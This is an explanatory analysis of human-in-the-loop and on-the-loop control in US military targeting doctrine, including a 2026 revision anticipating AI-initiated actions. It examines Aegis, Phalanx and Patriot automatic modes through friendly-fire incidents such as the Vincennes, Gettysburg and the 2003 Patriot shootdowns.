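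But the terms are also easy to use loosely. DiNapoli cites Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman, who argued in 2024 for AI decisions with "a very strong human in the loop". Whether a person has to approve an action before it happens is a yes-or-no question, and it is unclear from Foster's phrase what "very strong" means.

### How commanders choose targets

The main doctrine on choosing what to attack is Joint Publication 3-60, *Joint Targeting*. The latest edition that outsiders can read is the one that the Department of Defense (2018) issued in September 2018. It describes a cycle that runs roughly as follows:

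1. **Objectives.** Commanders set out what they want to achieve.
2. **Target development.** Analysts search intelligence databases, compile an electronic folder on each target and nominate targets for attack.
3. **Weapon matching.** Software works out which weapon and aircraft would have the desired effect with the smallest force.
4. **Approval.** The commander of the joint force approves a list of targets in order of priority.
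5. **Execution.** Staff send the approved list electronically to the units that will carry out the attacks.
6. **Assessment.** Analysts estimate the damage and recommend whether to attack again.

This cycle has a human in the loop at step 4. If the commander does nothing, the nominated targets stay off the list and nobody attacks them. People also have time to think, because the air component starts planning about three days before its aircraft fly. It usually works on at least five daily orders at once, from one in early planning to one under assessment.

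Dynamic targeting is a faster process for targets that appear suddenly or may soon move. The 2018 edition gives the example of a newly discovered anti-aircraft battery near American aircraft supporting ground troops. The director of the operations centre, who monitors the battle, may conclude that an Army missile is the quickest and most effective way to destroy it. Commanders normally rely on the director's advice about which weapon to use and which other targets to put off. The director must also consider the consequences of doing nothing, since the battery could shoot down an aircraft while the staff deliberate.

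The automation in the 2018 edition is mostly databases, standard message formats and weapons calculations, but the edition still warns staff against "the temptation to rely on automation for targeting expertise". One of its examples is a weather feed that passes straight from one machine to another. The person who receives it may not know the data's weaknesses, or whether a forecaster has looked at it. Even if the approval step works as intended, that person could approve a strike using information that is wrong or out of date.

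### The revision of April 2026

The Pentagon approved a new edition of the joint targeting publication in April 2026 without announcing it. Bloomberg obtained a copy and reported on it in June, in a story that NDTV republished. The document is unclassified, but the Pentagon has not released it, so what the public knows about the new text comes from Bloomberg's account and the passages it quoted. A Joint Staff spokesperson confirmed that the revision was significant and named a new chapter covering AI as one of the main updates.

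That chapter, on the future of targeting, describes current practice as "human in the loop" systems, "in which a human initiates actions". It predicts that these will evolve into "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It even says that the speed of future wars and the progress of America's adversaries in AI "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems".

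The quoted words suggest that the second arrangement puts a human on the loop, but they also fit a human in the loop. Suppose that software detects the anti-aircraft battery in the 2018 example, matches it with the Army missile, checks the flight path for friendly aircraft and orders the launch after a countdown unless an officer who is watching cancels it. That officer is on the loop. If the software instead sends a drone for a closer look and prepares the launcher, but waits for an officer to order the shot, the officer is in the loop for the attack, even though AI has initiated several actions under human monitoring.

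"Initiates" is also ambiguous when applied to current systems. When a program recommends a target and a person approves it, either could be said to have initiated the attack. If the program did, some current targeting software already goes beyond what the publication calls current practice. Asking whether the attack goes ahead without the person's approval avoids this ambiguity, because an unapproved recommendation does not launch an attack.

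"Monitoring" leaves out even more, because a person may be able to monitor a system without having a control that stops it, or enough time to use one. None of the passages that Bloomberg quoted mentions an override or a minimum time to intervene. In its 2009 flight plan, the US Air Force also expected people to move from in the loop to on the loop, but it wanted them to be able to override the machine instantly.

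"Completely autonomous systems" is even vaguer. The directive already calls a weapon autonomous when it selects its own targets under an operator's supervision, so "completely" suggests that there is no supervisor and the human is out of the loop. But the phrase may mean only that the system performs every step of an engagement by itself while someone watches. A definition elsewhere in the publication could resolve this, but Bloomberg did not report one.

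Bloomberg called the document the most explicit sign so far that the Pentagon is focused on removing humans from life-and-death decisions. The quotations support a weaker claim, since complete autonomy is described only as something that "may" become necessary. The chapter also cannot authorise a weapon, so a service that wanted to field a completely autonomous one would still have to put it through the directive's senior review or obtain a waiver.

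The change still matters because doctrine shapes what officers learn, rehearse and ask industry to build. Officers trained to monitor machines will find it natural to ask for machines that need only monitoring. Plans and units that depend on such a weapon might already exist by the time senior officials review it.

It is unclear how much of the chapter reflects the Trump administration's wish to adopt AI faster. The Joint Staff described the revision as the result of several years' work drawing on exercises, wargames and an assessment of the future security environment. The previous update dates from September 2024, before Trump returned to office, so some of the thinking may predate his administration. In its account, the Joint Staff did not indicate when the sentence on complete autonomy was added.

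### The cautions in the new text

The revised publication also contains warnings, including one against relying too heavily on what AI produces "without human oversight". This would rule out acting on an AI system's conclusions with nobody watching, but it is compatible with a human on the loop, because a person who monitors the system and can stop it is providing oversight. The warning does not specify how much oversight is enough.

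Another passage acknowledges that relying on AI alone raises serious moral and legal dilemmas, and that the military needs unambiguous ethical guidelines to deal with them. The publication does not supply those guidelines, though the overdue new edition of Directive 3000.09 might. Officers already have access to the publication's vision of AI that initiates actions, which was released within the military, but there is no public sign yet of the guidelines it calls necessary.

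Bloomberg also quoted a line from an appendix, that "automation is not a replacement for human thinking or proactive communications". The 2018 edition uses the same words to conclude a discussion of databases and data standards. They are therefore not a response to AI that chooses targets, and their retention is weak evidence of how the Pentagon now sees the danger.

The publication holds commanders responsible for the "priorities, effects, and timing" of attacks in their area, and for obeying the laws of war, whatever automated tools they use. The first responsibility resembles language in the 2018 edition that gives a maritime commander authority over attacks in a particular area of sea. This is a sensible rule for deciding which of several commanders is in charge. It is a weaker safeguard against machine error, because a commander can be responsible for an attack without having known about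 it, for example if a warship's automatic gun fires while its commander is asleep.

There is a reasonable case for the rest of the chapter, which suggests that AI could compare data from several sources to corroborate what intelligence officers have collected. Some targeting experts told Bloomberg that more AI might prevent mistakes, for example by automatically checking a proposed target against public maps and flagging anomalies for a person to review. A tool like this gives the person more information and leaves the approval with them. This argument does not extend to AI that initiates attacks, which the chapter also promotes.

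### Is a human "always in the loop"?

When Bloomberg asked about this revision, a Pentagon official replied that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions." The official added that the department's AI technologies "do not autonomously select or strike targets" and that commanders remain in charge of every decision.

The statement is about the present and the new chapter is about the future, so they do not directly contradict each other. The chapter itself says that current systems have a human in the loop. But "always" sounds like a promise, and the Pentagon would break that promise if it later adopted completely autonomous systems for decisions it regards as critical.

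Whether the statement is true therefore depends on what counts as a critical operational decision. If every engagement counts, the statement is false for any ship or base whose guns are in automatic mode. It can be true if the critical decision is the one to switch a gun to automatic. If an officer did this in the morning and the gun fired at forty rockets during the day, a human would have been in the loop for the decision to switch modes and on the loop for the forty engagements. The official did not say which definition the Pentagon uses.

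The second claim, that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously, is firmer because it has no qualifying word like "critical". But it depends on what counts as AI. The Phalanx gun can select and shoot at a missile by itself, but its software long predates the current generation of AI, so an official could reasonably leave it out. The assurance therefore covers fewer weapons than the directive does, and omits those that have been selecting targets by themselves for decades.

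Other officials have been more candid about the limits. At a symposium in February 2024, Craig Martell, then the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, discussed whether there would always be a human in the loop for every autonomous decision. "I don't think that's ..." he told The Washington Times (2024). He said someone would always be accountable, but the nature of people's contribution would change. Colonel Matt Strohmeyer told reporters at the same event that the department was moving from human-driven decisions to human-supervised actions. His wording is close to that of the doctrine the Pentagon approved two years later, under a different president.

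Trump appeared to take a stricter position in April 2026, the month of the revision. Good Morning America (2026) reported that he told Time magazine a human would always make lethal decisions. But he then called it "a decision that a president has to make". Presidents do not approve individual shots, so he may have meant the decision to go to war or authorise a major strike. His remark is weak evidence about what a lieutenant at a missile battery would have to approve.

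On the day Bloomberg's report appeared, the Pentagon announced a set of AI tools for managing battles and choosing targets. The Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting* describes the tools as a way to shorten the time it takes to turn intelligence into options for commanders. Such tools leave a human in the loop if nothing happens until a commander chooses an option. David Deptula, a retired Air Force general who planned much of the 1991 air campaign against Iraq, told Task & Purpose that the critical distinction is between AI "supporting the kill chain" and AI "controlling" it. The Pentagon's public statements describe AI in a supporting role, but the targeting publication describes a future in which AI initiates actions, which is at least a step towards control.

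Practice can also change faster than both. According to AFCEA, an association for military communications and intelligence professionals, Cameron Stanley, who held Martell's old post in 2026, said the Army's artillery school teaches that one fire support cell can handle 13 or 14 targets a day. He contrasted this with 13,000 targets in 38 days in the Iran war, and attributed the higher number to the new use of digital tools rather than to doctrine. The comparison is loose because the first figure is for a single cell and the second is for an entire operation. He also put the wartime rate at more than 1,000 a day, but his own totals average about 340. Still, if units succeed by departing from the manual, it is a poor guide to how much time people spend on each target.

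### What the services' own methods leave open

The 2018 edition summarises how the land, sea, air and special operations forces each choose targets. Its appendices on these methods and on automation never use "in the loop" or "on the loop". Like the joint publication, the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* has a separate appendix on automation.

| Document or method | What people decide | Loop terms |
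|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 (2023) | Which targets to attack, unless the weapon is autonomous | Not used in its policy or definitions |
| Joint targeting (2018) | Which targets go on the approved list | Not used in the appendices on automation and service methods |
| Land forces (2018) | Which categories of target to look for and how to attack them | Not used in the summary |
| Maritime forces (2018) | Which targets take priority, with warfare commanders handling those that appear suddenly | Not used in the summary |
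| Air forces (2018) | Which nominated targets go into the daily plan | Not used in the summary |
| Special operations forces (2018) | Whom or what to find, often on the basis of the last raid | Not used in the summary |
| Joint targeting (2026), as Bloomberg reported it | At present, when to initiate an action; in future, perhaps whether to stop one | "In the loop" means that a human initiates actions |

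The documents agree that commanders answer for attacks and that automation should help them, but differ over when a person makes the key decision. The land targeting method, whose four steps are decide, detect, deliver and assess, shows why this difference could cause problems. In the first step, officers choose categories of target before anyone has found a specific target. Soldiers and sensors then look for targets in those categories, and units attack what they find.

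While people carry out the detect and deliver steps, someone still has to recognise a particular vehicle and order the shot. If a machine took over both steps, it would be selecting the targets under Directive 3000.09, because the category that staff choose in advance is not a specific target group. The weapon would therefore be autonomous and need senior review, even if the army had followed its usual method and an officer could say that a human had made the decision by choosing the category.

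Special operations forces put the most emphasis on speed. They find and fix a target, "finish" it, then exploit and analyse what they capture to get leads on the next one. The target may be a single person among civilians. Identification is hardest here, and the pressure to act before the leads go out of date discourages slow approval.

The term "autonomous operation" can also mislead readers of air-defence doctrine. It has traditionally described a unit that has lost contact with its headquarters, so that its own commander takes full responsibility for deciding what to engage. A missile battery can be autonomous in this sense even if a soldier must approve every launch.

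One response to the variety of terms is to treat the types of control as settings. A commentary from the National Defense University, which trains senior officers, describes in-the-loop, on-the-loop and "near-the-loop" control as modes, and says authority can shift between them as circumstances change. This fits weapons that already have manual and automatic modes. It also makes switching modes one of the most important decisions in a battle, so doctrine would have to specify who may make that decision, based on what information, and what returns the system to the stricter mode.

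The Army may need answers soon, because on 1 October 2026 its acting secretary, Adam Telle, ordered it to speed up the fielding of "autonomous fires", meaning artillery and missiles, by fiscal year 2028, which begins in October 2027. The National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* reports that he also ordered autonomous units in aviation, armour and artillery formations, and more careers in uncrewed systems and robotics. The order does not necessarily mean weapons that select their own targets, since a launcher that drives and reloads itself might also qualify. But the soldiers in those units will need manuals that specify whether they must order each shot or only step in to stop one.

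## Aegis and Phalanx: ships that defend themselves in seconds

A warship under missile attack may have less than a minute to react. For decades, the US Navy has therefore equipped its ships with defences that can fire either on an order or without one, depending on how the crew sets them. Aegis, the combat system on the Navy's cruisers and destroyers, links radar and computers to long-range interceptor missiles. The Phalanx gun shoots at whatever gets past the interceptors.

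### From manual to automatic

The Aegis radar has fixed panels instead of a rotating dish. It can search the sky, track more than 100 objects and guide missiles at the same time, according to the U.S. Navy's *AEGIS Weapon System*, a fact file from 2021. One computer classifies each object, and another assigns missiles to the threatening ones and calculates how to hit them. *Fire Control Systems*, an older Navy training text, describes Aegis as the Navy's first system able to react fully automatically to an intense air attack.

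Paul Scharre's book *Army of None* (2018) lists four settings that determine how much of the sequence Aegis runs by itself. In manual, people direct each engagement. In semi-automatic and Auto SM, software does more of the preparation, but a person must still act before a missile launches. These three settings keep the human in the loop. Auto-Special puts the human on the loop, because Aegis launches at any track that meets conditions the crew has set unless somebody stops it.

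The crew can also block a launch with hardware. *Trust in the Machine* (Montgomery, 2019), a Naval War College paper by a serving Navy commander, describes a keyed Fire Inhibit Switch that disables the missile launchers. With the key in the off position, no missile can launch until someone turns it, whatever the software recommends. Montgomery reports that the Navy deliberately put this stopping point before the engagement, and that it normally ran Aegis with a human in the loop, even though the system could work under supervision alone.

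*Close-In Weapons Subsystem*, another training text, lists only two anti-aircraft modes for the Phalanx, automatic and manual. The gun has its own radar and hardly depends on the rest of the ship. In automatic mode, it searches for, detects, evaluates, tracks and fires at targets by itself, and assesses whether it has destroyed them. The U.S. Navy says no other close-in weapon in service can do all of that.

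The two kinds of control may differ little in a third system, the Ship Self-Defense System. It combines tracks from several sensors and ranks the threats. According to *Phalanx Close-in Weapon System (CIWS)*, also from the Navy's training material, it then displays a recommendation to engage or, in automatic mode, fires the weapons, jams the incoming missile or launches decoys. The sensors and the ranking are the same in both cases.

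### Doctrine statements: rules the crew writes in advance

Operators define what an Aegis ship shoots at in an automatic setting by typing if-then rules, called doctrine statements, into the command computer. Montgomery lists the properties a rule can use: a track's position, altitude, speed and course, how close it will pass to the ship, whether it is in the air or on the water, and how it responds to identification friend or foe (IFF). IFF is an electronic challenge that a friendly aircraft's transponder answers with a code.

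Under one hypothetical rule, Aegis would treat an airborne object as hostile and assign a missile to it if the object was heading for the ship at more than 250 metres per second, below 100 metres and within 30 kilometres, and gave no friendly IFF reply. In Auto-Special, Aegis would fire at any object that met all these conditions, while in the other settings an operator would still have to act.

Operators write these rules before a deployment, using intelligence about the missiles in the region, and should rewrite them when the ship moves to a region with different threats. Much of the human judgment in an automatic engagement therefore happens days or weeks earlier, when the crew has time to debate the thresholds and test them against past flights. But the crew has to set the thresholds without knowing which aircraft or missiles the ship will encounter. Raising the minimum speed in the invented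 rule, for example, would protect more friendly jets but let more slow missiles through.

The rule also describes a type of target instead of particular targets. Under Directive 3000.09, Aegis in Auto-Special is therefore an operator-supervised autonomous weapon. It needs no senior review if it selects only materiel targets and is defending a crewed ship against a time-critical or saturation attack.

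Judging in advance works only if the people who write the rules can predict what those rules will do. Montgomery interviewed Aegis operators and found that many distrusted the automatic setting, partly because they did not understand how several doctrine statements would interact. They also knew that rough air and cluttered coastlines can make a radar detect things that are not there, or miss things that are. Frequent software updates also mean that crews must keep relearning the system. Filipoff warns in *How the Fleet Forgot to Fight, Pt. 4* that scripted training can hide a decline in this sort of technical competence.

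*Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a report by the advocacy group ARI, argues that the conditions for meaningful oversight are largely fixed once a weapon enters service. Aegis is a partial exception because its crew can rewrite the rules at sea. But the crew can do little about the radar's error rate or the design of the displays, both of which affect whether an operator spots a mistake.

### How many seconds a person has

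A missile that skims the sea stays hidden behind the curve of the Earth until it is close. A radar can first detect it at a distance of about 4.12(√h₁ + √h₂) kilometres, where h₁ and h₂ are the heights of the radar and the missile in metres. A radar 20 metres above the water can first detect a missile flying at 5 metres when it is about 27.6 kilometres away.

Suppose the ship needs 10 seconds to form a reliable track, and the crew wants to destroy the missile when it is 5 kilometres away, using an interceptor that averages 900 metres per second. The time left to decide depends heavily on the missile's speed.

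| Step | Missile at 300 m/s | Missile at 900 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Missile flies from the horizon to 5 km | 75.5 s | 25.2 s |
| Ship forms a track | −10 s | −10 s |
| Interceptor flies out to 5 km | −5.6 s | −5.6 s |
| Time left to decide | about 60 s | about 10 s |

In the fictional attack that opens Montgomery's paper, Chinese missiles arrive at Mach 3, or roughly 1,000 metres per second. By the same arithmetic, that speed would leave about 7 seconds for a decision. Tripling the speed cuts the decision time to a sixth because the ship's own delays stay the same.

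The other assumptions matter most for fast missiles. Halving the time to form a track would add 5 seconds, which lengthens the short window by half but the long one by only a twelfth. Mounting the radar at 30 metres instead of 20 would give the crew about 14 seconds against the fast missile, while a missile flying at 3 metres would leave them about 7. The formula also assumes ordinary weather, but unusual layers of air can bend radar beams more or less than normal, putting the real horizon further away or nearer.

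The captain's choice of where to intercept has an even larger effect. Intercepting the fast missile 2 kilometres from the ship would raise the decision time to about 16 seconds, but if the interceptor missed, the missile would hit the ship about 2 seconds later. A cautious captain might plan the first interception at 10 kilometres to leave time for another shot. That would leave about 38 seconds to decide against the slow missile and none against the fast one, since the interceptor would have to launch before the track was ready.

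A radar aircraft flying at 7,000 metres could in principle detect the same missile from about 350 kilometres away, which would give the ship more than six minutes' warning of even the fast one. The ten-second window applies to a ship that depends on its own radar or has lost its links to other sensors.

An operator who has a minute to approve a shot can check the IFF reply, look at where the object came from, ask an air controller whether a friendly jet is returning and get an order from the captain. That is enough time to catch a gross error if people and equipment are working properly. In ten seconds, the operator can notice an alert, read a few numbers and press a key. Approval then mostly means accepting the machine's classification, unless the operator already has information the machine lacks, such as word that a helicopter is due from that direction.

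A supervisor with a veto may have less time. An early shot destroys the missile further out, so there is no reason for an automatic system to use up the minute before launching. If it fired as soon as it had a track, its interceptor would meet the slow missile after about 20 seconds and the fast one after about 10. The supervisor would have only those seconds to call off the shot, assuming the crew could still abort the interceptor in flight.

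Against the slow missile, then, a person who must approve the shot has more time to think than a person who can only stop it. Designers could give the supervisor more time by making the system pause before launch. The ship would have time for a pause against the slow missile, but against the fast one it would use up most of the time that automatic fire is meant to save.

The Phalanx leaves even less time. A missile that survives an interception attempt at 5 kilometres reaches the ship in about 17 seconds at the slower speed and under 6 at the faster, and the gun has to hit it well before then. A sailor could approve one burst at a slow missile, but with a faster missile, or several arriving together, the gun would probably fire too late if it had to wait for approval.

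### USS Vincennes, 1988

The deadliest mistake involving an Aegis ship happened with a human in the loop. On 3 July 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, a joint civilian and military airfield. About seven minutes later, the ship shot the airliner down with two missiles, killing all 290 people aboard.

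The Navy's inquiry, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, compared the crew's reports with the ship's recordings. Crew members had associated the aircraft with an Iranian F-14 fighter and told the captain that it was descending towards them and picking up speed. Aegis had measured the airliner correctly, and the recordings showed it climbing steadily along a commercial air route and transmitting a civilian code. Fogarty concluded that stress, fixation on the task and unconscious distortion of data might have played a major role in the incident.

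Captain Will Rogers authorised the launch after radio warnings had gone unanswered. If he had done nothing, Aegis would not have fired. The crew had far more time than those in the missile examples, although it was also fighting a surface battle. Fogarty's inquiry led to a recommendation that commanders' large screens be able to show altitude, which operators had to read from smaller displays. The correct altitude was available, but a busy officer could easily miss it or misreport it.

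An automatic setting might have spared the airliner, which was thousands of metres up, too high to meet the hypothetical rule for sea-skimming missiles. But a captain who feared Iranian fighters might have written a much broader rule, and an automatic system would have applied it to an airliner without anyone having a chance to reconsider.

### USS Jarrett and USS Missouri, 1991

The Phalanx failed in a different way during the Gulf War. In February 1991, Iraq fired a Silkworm anti-ship missile towards the battleship USS Missouri, which launched chaff, a cloud of metallic strips that confuses radar. The frigate USS Jarrett was sailing 2 to 3 miles away with its Phalanx in automatic target-acquisition mode. According to a later Pentagon account of friendly fire in the war, the gun locked on to the chaff and fired a burst, and four rounds hit the Missouri without injuring anyone.

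Two human decisions led to the Missouri being hit. The Jarrett's crew had put the gun in automatic mode, and the Missouri's crew had launched the chaff. Both decisions were reasonable with an enemy missile in the air. Nobody chose the Missouri as a target, and strictly speaking the gun was not targeting it either. The gun was firing at the chaff and hit the Missouri because the ship was near its line of fire.

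To stop the gun, a supervisor would have had to recognise within seconds that it had locked on to a friendly ship's decoy. The crew had a better chance to prevent the accident beforehand, by keeping the two ships further apart or by blocking fire in the Missouri's direction. The Phalanx's short range, its small ammunition load and the battleship's armour limited the damage.

### USS Gettysburg, 2024

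In the early hours of 22 December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an American F/A-18 Super Hornet over the Red Sea and narrowly missed another. The cruiser was responsible for defending the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman and its group from air attack. American aircraft had just struck targets in Yemen, and the Houthis, the rebel group that controls much of the country, had responded with drones and cruise missiles. Both Super Hornets were returning to land on the carrier.

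The Gettysburg's crew mistook the first jet for a Houthi cruise missile. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that people aboard believed every friendly aircraft had landed and had tagged the two jets as "unknown". The cruiser fired two SM-2 missiles about a minute apart. The first jet's crew saw a missile turn towards them and ejected before it struck, and rescuers pulled both from the sea. The second jet's crew flew on with afterburners lit, and the missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind them. The cruiser also targeted a third Super Hornet but did not fire at it.

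Unlike on the Vincennes, much of the equipment was giving the crew a bad picture. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* sets out the faults that investigators found:

- The ship's IFF had failed repeatedly, and the sailors on watch did not know that it was not working.
- Link 16, the network through which ships and aircraft share their positions, had been dropping out for weeks.
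- The crew had cut back the ship's radar coverage so that a helicopter could land, and restored it only shortly before the shooting.
- The radar aircraft overhead was having trouble with its own radar.

The radar gap probably kept the crew from following the jets' earlier path, which would have helped them tell a returning aircraft from a missile. The ship had also spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the carrier group, and its officers had not helped plan the strikes. The Navy's summary, *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (U.S. Fleet Forces Command, 2025), blames a lack of joint training, of cohesion across the group and of "forceful backup" aboard the cruiser, meaning that subordinates did not challenge the captain firmly enough.

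Neither the summary nor the press accounts of the investigation specify which mode Aegis was in. But investigators judged the captain's "decision to shoot", which indicates that a human was in the loop and ordered the engagement. Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* reported that they found the decision wrong given all the information available to him, and neither "reasonable" nor "prudent". They also found that people at several levels could have prevented it. Captain Justin Hodges left the ship in January 2025, at the end of what The Washington Times (2025) described as a standard two-year tour. The redacted report does not make clear whether the Navy removed him for cause.

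The aftermath is some of the best evidence on how quickly people can stop a mistake. A voice on the radio said "Stop shooting at us", and a lawyer with the carrier group noticed friendly tracks where the screens had shown a missile. Air Force Times reports that the battle watch captain still took almost five minutes to order anyone to break off or cease fire. These people were not supervising an automatic weapon, and a trained Phalanx operator with a hand near the stop control would react much faster. But like any supervisor, they had to realise that the picture on the screen was false, and that took far longer than 60 seconds.

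The Navy says it has since spent more than $55 million correcting Aegis deficiencies and started 15 training initiatives. It found that the IFF software fault affected other ships as well as the Gettysburg. A working IFF helps a captain who approves each shot, and it matters even more in automatic mode, where a missing reply can be one of the conditions for firing.

### The case for supervised fire, and its limits

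The case for supervised automatic fire is stronger for ships than for most other users. Against a fast missile that appears at the horizon, a rule requiring human approval would often mean losing the ship. The threat is moving towards the people the weapon protects, and the targets are machines, mostly without anyone aboard. The crew can limit the defence to a certain distance, altitude and direction. They know what they have switched on, can watch it work and are close enough to shut it down.

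Montgomery goes further, arguing that the human in the loop "should not, and cannot, be the backstop" for uncertainty about the machine. The Vincennes case partly supports her, since the captain had several minutes and correct data and still approved the firing that killed 290 people. But the operators she interviewed distrusted Aegis because its radar sometimes detects things that do not exist. Without the approval step, the radar would still produce those false tracks, and the ship would launch missiles at some of them.

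A supervisor's veto is also better at limiting damage than at preventing it. CNAS's *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* points out that an operator may learn of a failure only after it has happened, and can then stop the next shot. The harm done in the meantime depends on the weapon's reach, rate of fire and ammunition, and on how long somebody takes to intervene. A Phalanx in the wrong mode endangers whatever is within a few miles, while an Aegis cruiser can hit aircraft much further away and carries enough missiles to repeat a mistake many times. The Army's Patriot batteries, which shot down friendly aircraft in 2003, pose a similar problem on land.

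Only some attacks leave too little time for human approval, so the lack of time does not justify leaving a ship in automatic mode all day. Neither the Vincennes nor the Gettysburg was facing a missile at the horizon, and the Gettysburg's target was a jet coming in to land. A captain could let Aegis fire by itself at low, fast objects from the direction of a known threat, close that sector to friendly aircraft, and require approval for everything else. This would limit automatic fire to cases where approval adds least. It would still fail if pilots did not know the sector was closed, or if somebody forgot to reopen it.

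## Patriot in 2003: supervised fire that hit friendly aircraft

Patriot, the US Army's long-range air and missile defence system, can also fire with or without an operator's approval. During the invasion of Iraq in March and April 2003, it engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles and probably destroyed all of them. It also shot down two friendly jets, killing three airmen, and a third friendly jet attacked a Patriot battery.

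### What the crew sees and controls

A Patriot crew works in a truck-mounted cabin called the engagement control station. *Blue On Blue* (Riggs, 2004), a Dallas television investigation that relied partly on unnamed Army sources, described an officer and an assistant sitting there side by side, each watching a radar screen. The assistant uses a joystick to select, or "hook", a track and begin working out whether it is friendly. A command post at battalion headquarters coordinates several batteries.

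The software chooses a symbol for each object on the screens by comparing its flight path and other characteristics with stored criteria. One symbol stands for a ballistic missile and another for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on a radar's emissions. A missing reply to an IFF challenge counts towards a hostile classification. The crew can open a further display to see whether the object is flying as fast as a missile or as slowly as an aircraft, but this takes time, and a crew that trusts the symbol has little reason to do it.

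Hawley, an Army engineering psychologist, first worked on Patriot in the late 1970s. *Patriot Wars* (2017), his account for CNAS, describes two engagement modes. In semi-automatic mode the human is in the loop, and in automatic mode the human is on the loop. An operator can also abort a missile in flight.

Hawley's main complaint about Patriot's automatic mode is that crews have few chances to influence what the system engages once the mode is on. Engineers adapted the mode's logic from Safeguard, an American system for intercepting Soviet nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works much lower, where friendly aircraft fly and classification mistakes are more likely. When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, it told crews in its guidance not to use automatic mode.

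Ballistic missiles changed that, because intercepting one involves too many steps in too little time for a person to control each of them. Crews therefore switched to automatic mode against Iraqi Scud missiles in the 1991 Gulf War. There were anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft, but Hawley says the Army came out of the war proud of the system and increasingly willing to rely on its automatic mode.

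### 23 March: the British Tornado

At 2:48 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003, a Royal Air Force Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the British board of inquiry, a Patriot crew saw the symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. They sent an IFF challenge, got no reply and launched. Their missile killed the pilot and navigator instantly.

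The classification criteria were very broad because they covered anti-radiation missiles available anywhere in the world, and the Tornado met them as it began its descent. The board concluded that the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the weapons Iraq was known to have.

Both the Tornado and the Patriot battery had identification problems. The Tornado's IFF had a fault, most likely a loss of power that did not trigger a cockpit warning. The battery could send challenges in Mode 4, the encrypted form of IFF, but nobody had loaded the codes for Mode 1, an unencrypted form that all coalition aircraft used. The board thought the missing codes made the accident more likely, although a transponder without power might not have answered in either mode.

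The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew reached battalion headquarters by radio through a neighbouring battery. They lacked the wider picture of the airspace that might have shown them a friendly jet with a broken transponder. The board called this "autonomous" operation, a term that in air defence does not indicate the firing mode.

The ministry's summary does not specify the mode. It describes a crew who had about one minute to decide whether to engage and then launched the missile, which suggests that a person approved the shot. But Hawley attributes both shootdowns to the imprudent use of automatic mode. The evidence does not show whether the human was in or on the loop.

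Either way, the crew had a chance to prevent the shot. The board found that if they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. US Central Command (CENTCOM), which ran the war, concluded that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within the rules. American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reported that investigators found no negligence and that nobody was disciplined.

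### 25 March: the F-16 that fired back

Two days later, a Patriot radar locked on to a US Air Force F-16, and the pilot attacked the battery. Nobody was hurt. *Machine Failing* (2024), a journal article on how software contributes to military accidents, says the pilot destroyed the battery with a missile. Fox News' *Patriot Missile Problems Caused Friendly Fire Deaths* describes a more limited attack, in which the jet bombed a radar.

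The battery never launched at the F-16. The public accounts do not give its operating mode, the state of its communications or how many seconds anyone had to act, and they describe the error differently. Fox News reported that a Patriot system had mistakenly tracked the jet, while the Defense Science Board (2005), in a report on Patriot's performance in the war, emphasised that the pilot's side had mistaken the battery for an enemy missile system.

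The pilot decided to attack, so this was a mistake with a human in the loop. Patriot's modes may still have mattered indirectly. *Machine Failing* (2024) explains that pilots feared flying near the batteries because the radars so often locked on to them. A pilot cannot tell whether the soldiers below must approve a launch or whether the system will fire unless they stop it.

### 2 April: the Navy F/A-18

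After Patriot shot down the Tornado, commanders wanted another check before the system fired. They had batteries put their launchers on standby but leave the system in automatic mode. By default, Patriot would not fire, because no launcher was ready. But once a launcher was ready, the system would engage any qualifying track without a further order.

Just after midnight on 2 April, Lieutenant Nathan White was flying a Navy F/A-18 near Karbala in central Iraq when Patriot screens showed an incoming ballistic missile. According to Hawley, there was no missile, and radar interference had created a false track. *Machine Failing* explains that when Patriot radars operated close together and tracked the same aircraft, their pulses could produce "ghost tracks". IFF could not have exposed a ghost track because there was no aircraft at that position to reply.

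Operators at two batteries and the battalion's command post all accepted the track as a missile. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) quoted CENTCOM's finding that the matching reports made them "increasingly confident". If interference between radars caused the track, the reports were not independent, so their agreement was poor evidence of a missile. Riggs's sources said the supposed missile was predicted to hit one of the batteries, whose crew had only seconds left.

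In Hawley's account, the tactical director at the command post then gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant for the batteries to prepare, but they were in automatic mode, which he either did not know or had forgotten, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor switched on its own seeker near the supposed missile, found White's jet instead, and killed him.

CENTCOM's summary differs on two important points. It says that the operators mistook the jet itself for a missile and that the command post ordered the launch of two missiles. The second difference may be one of interpretation, since Hawley calls the order to ready the launchers "tantamount to an order to engage". Both points will be hard to resolve because, as Riggs found, none of the battalion's electronic data recorders had been working.

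The accounts of discipline also differ. Hawley says an Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director because he had not aborted the missile in flight, while CENTCOM announced that no disciplinary action was warranted. Both accounts could be true if senior officers rejected the recommendation. Hawley thought a reprimand would be unfair because the crews had done what the Army trained them to do.

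According to Riggs's sources, another battery about 100 miles to the south avoided the same mistake that night. Its crew saw the F/A-18 flying alongside White's change into a missile symbol on their screen. The officers had orders to launch, but they examined the flight data first and held fire. The next day, the battery that had shot down White saw 15 supposed missiles at once while out of contact with the command post. It had authority to fire, but its officers no longer trusted the screen.

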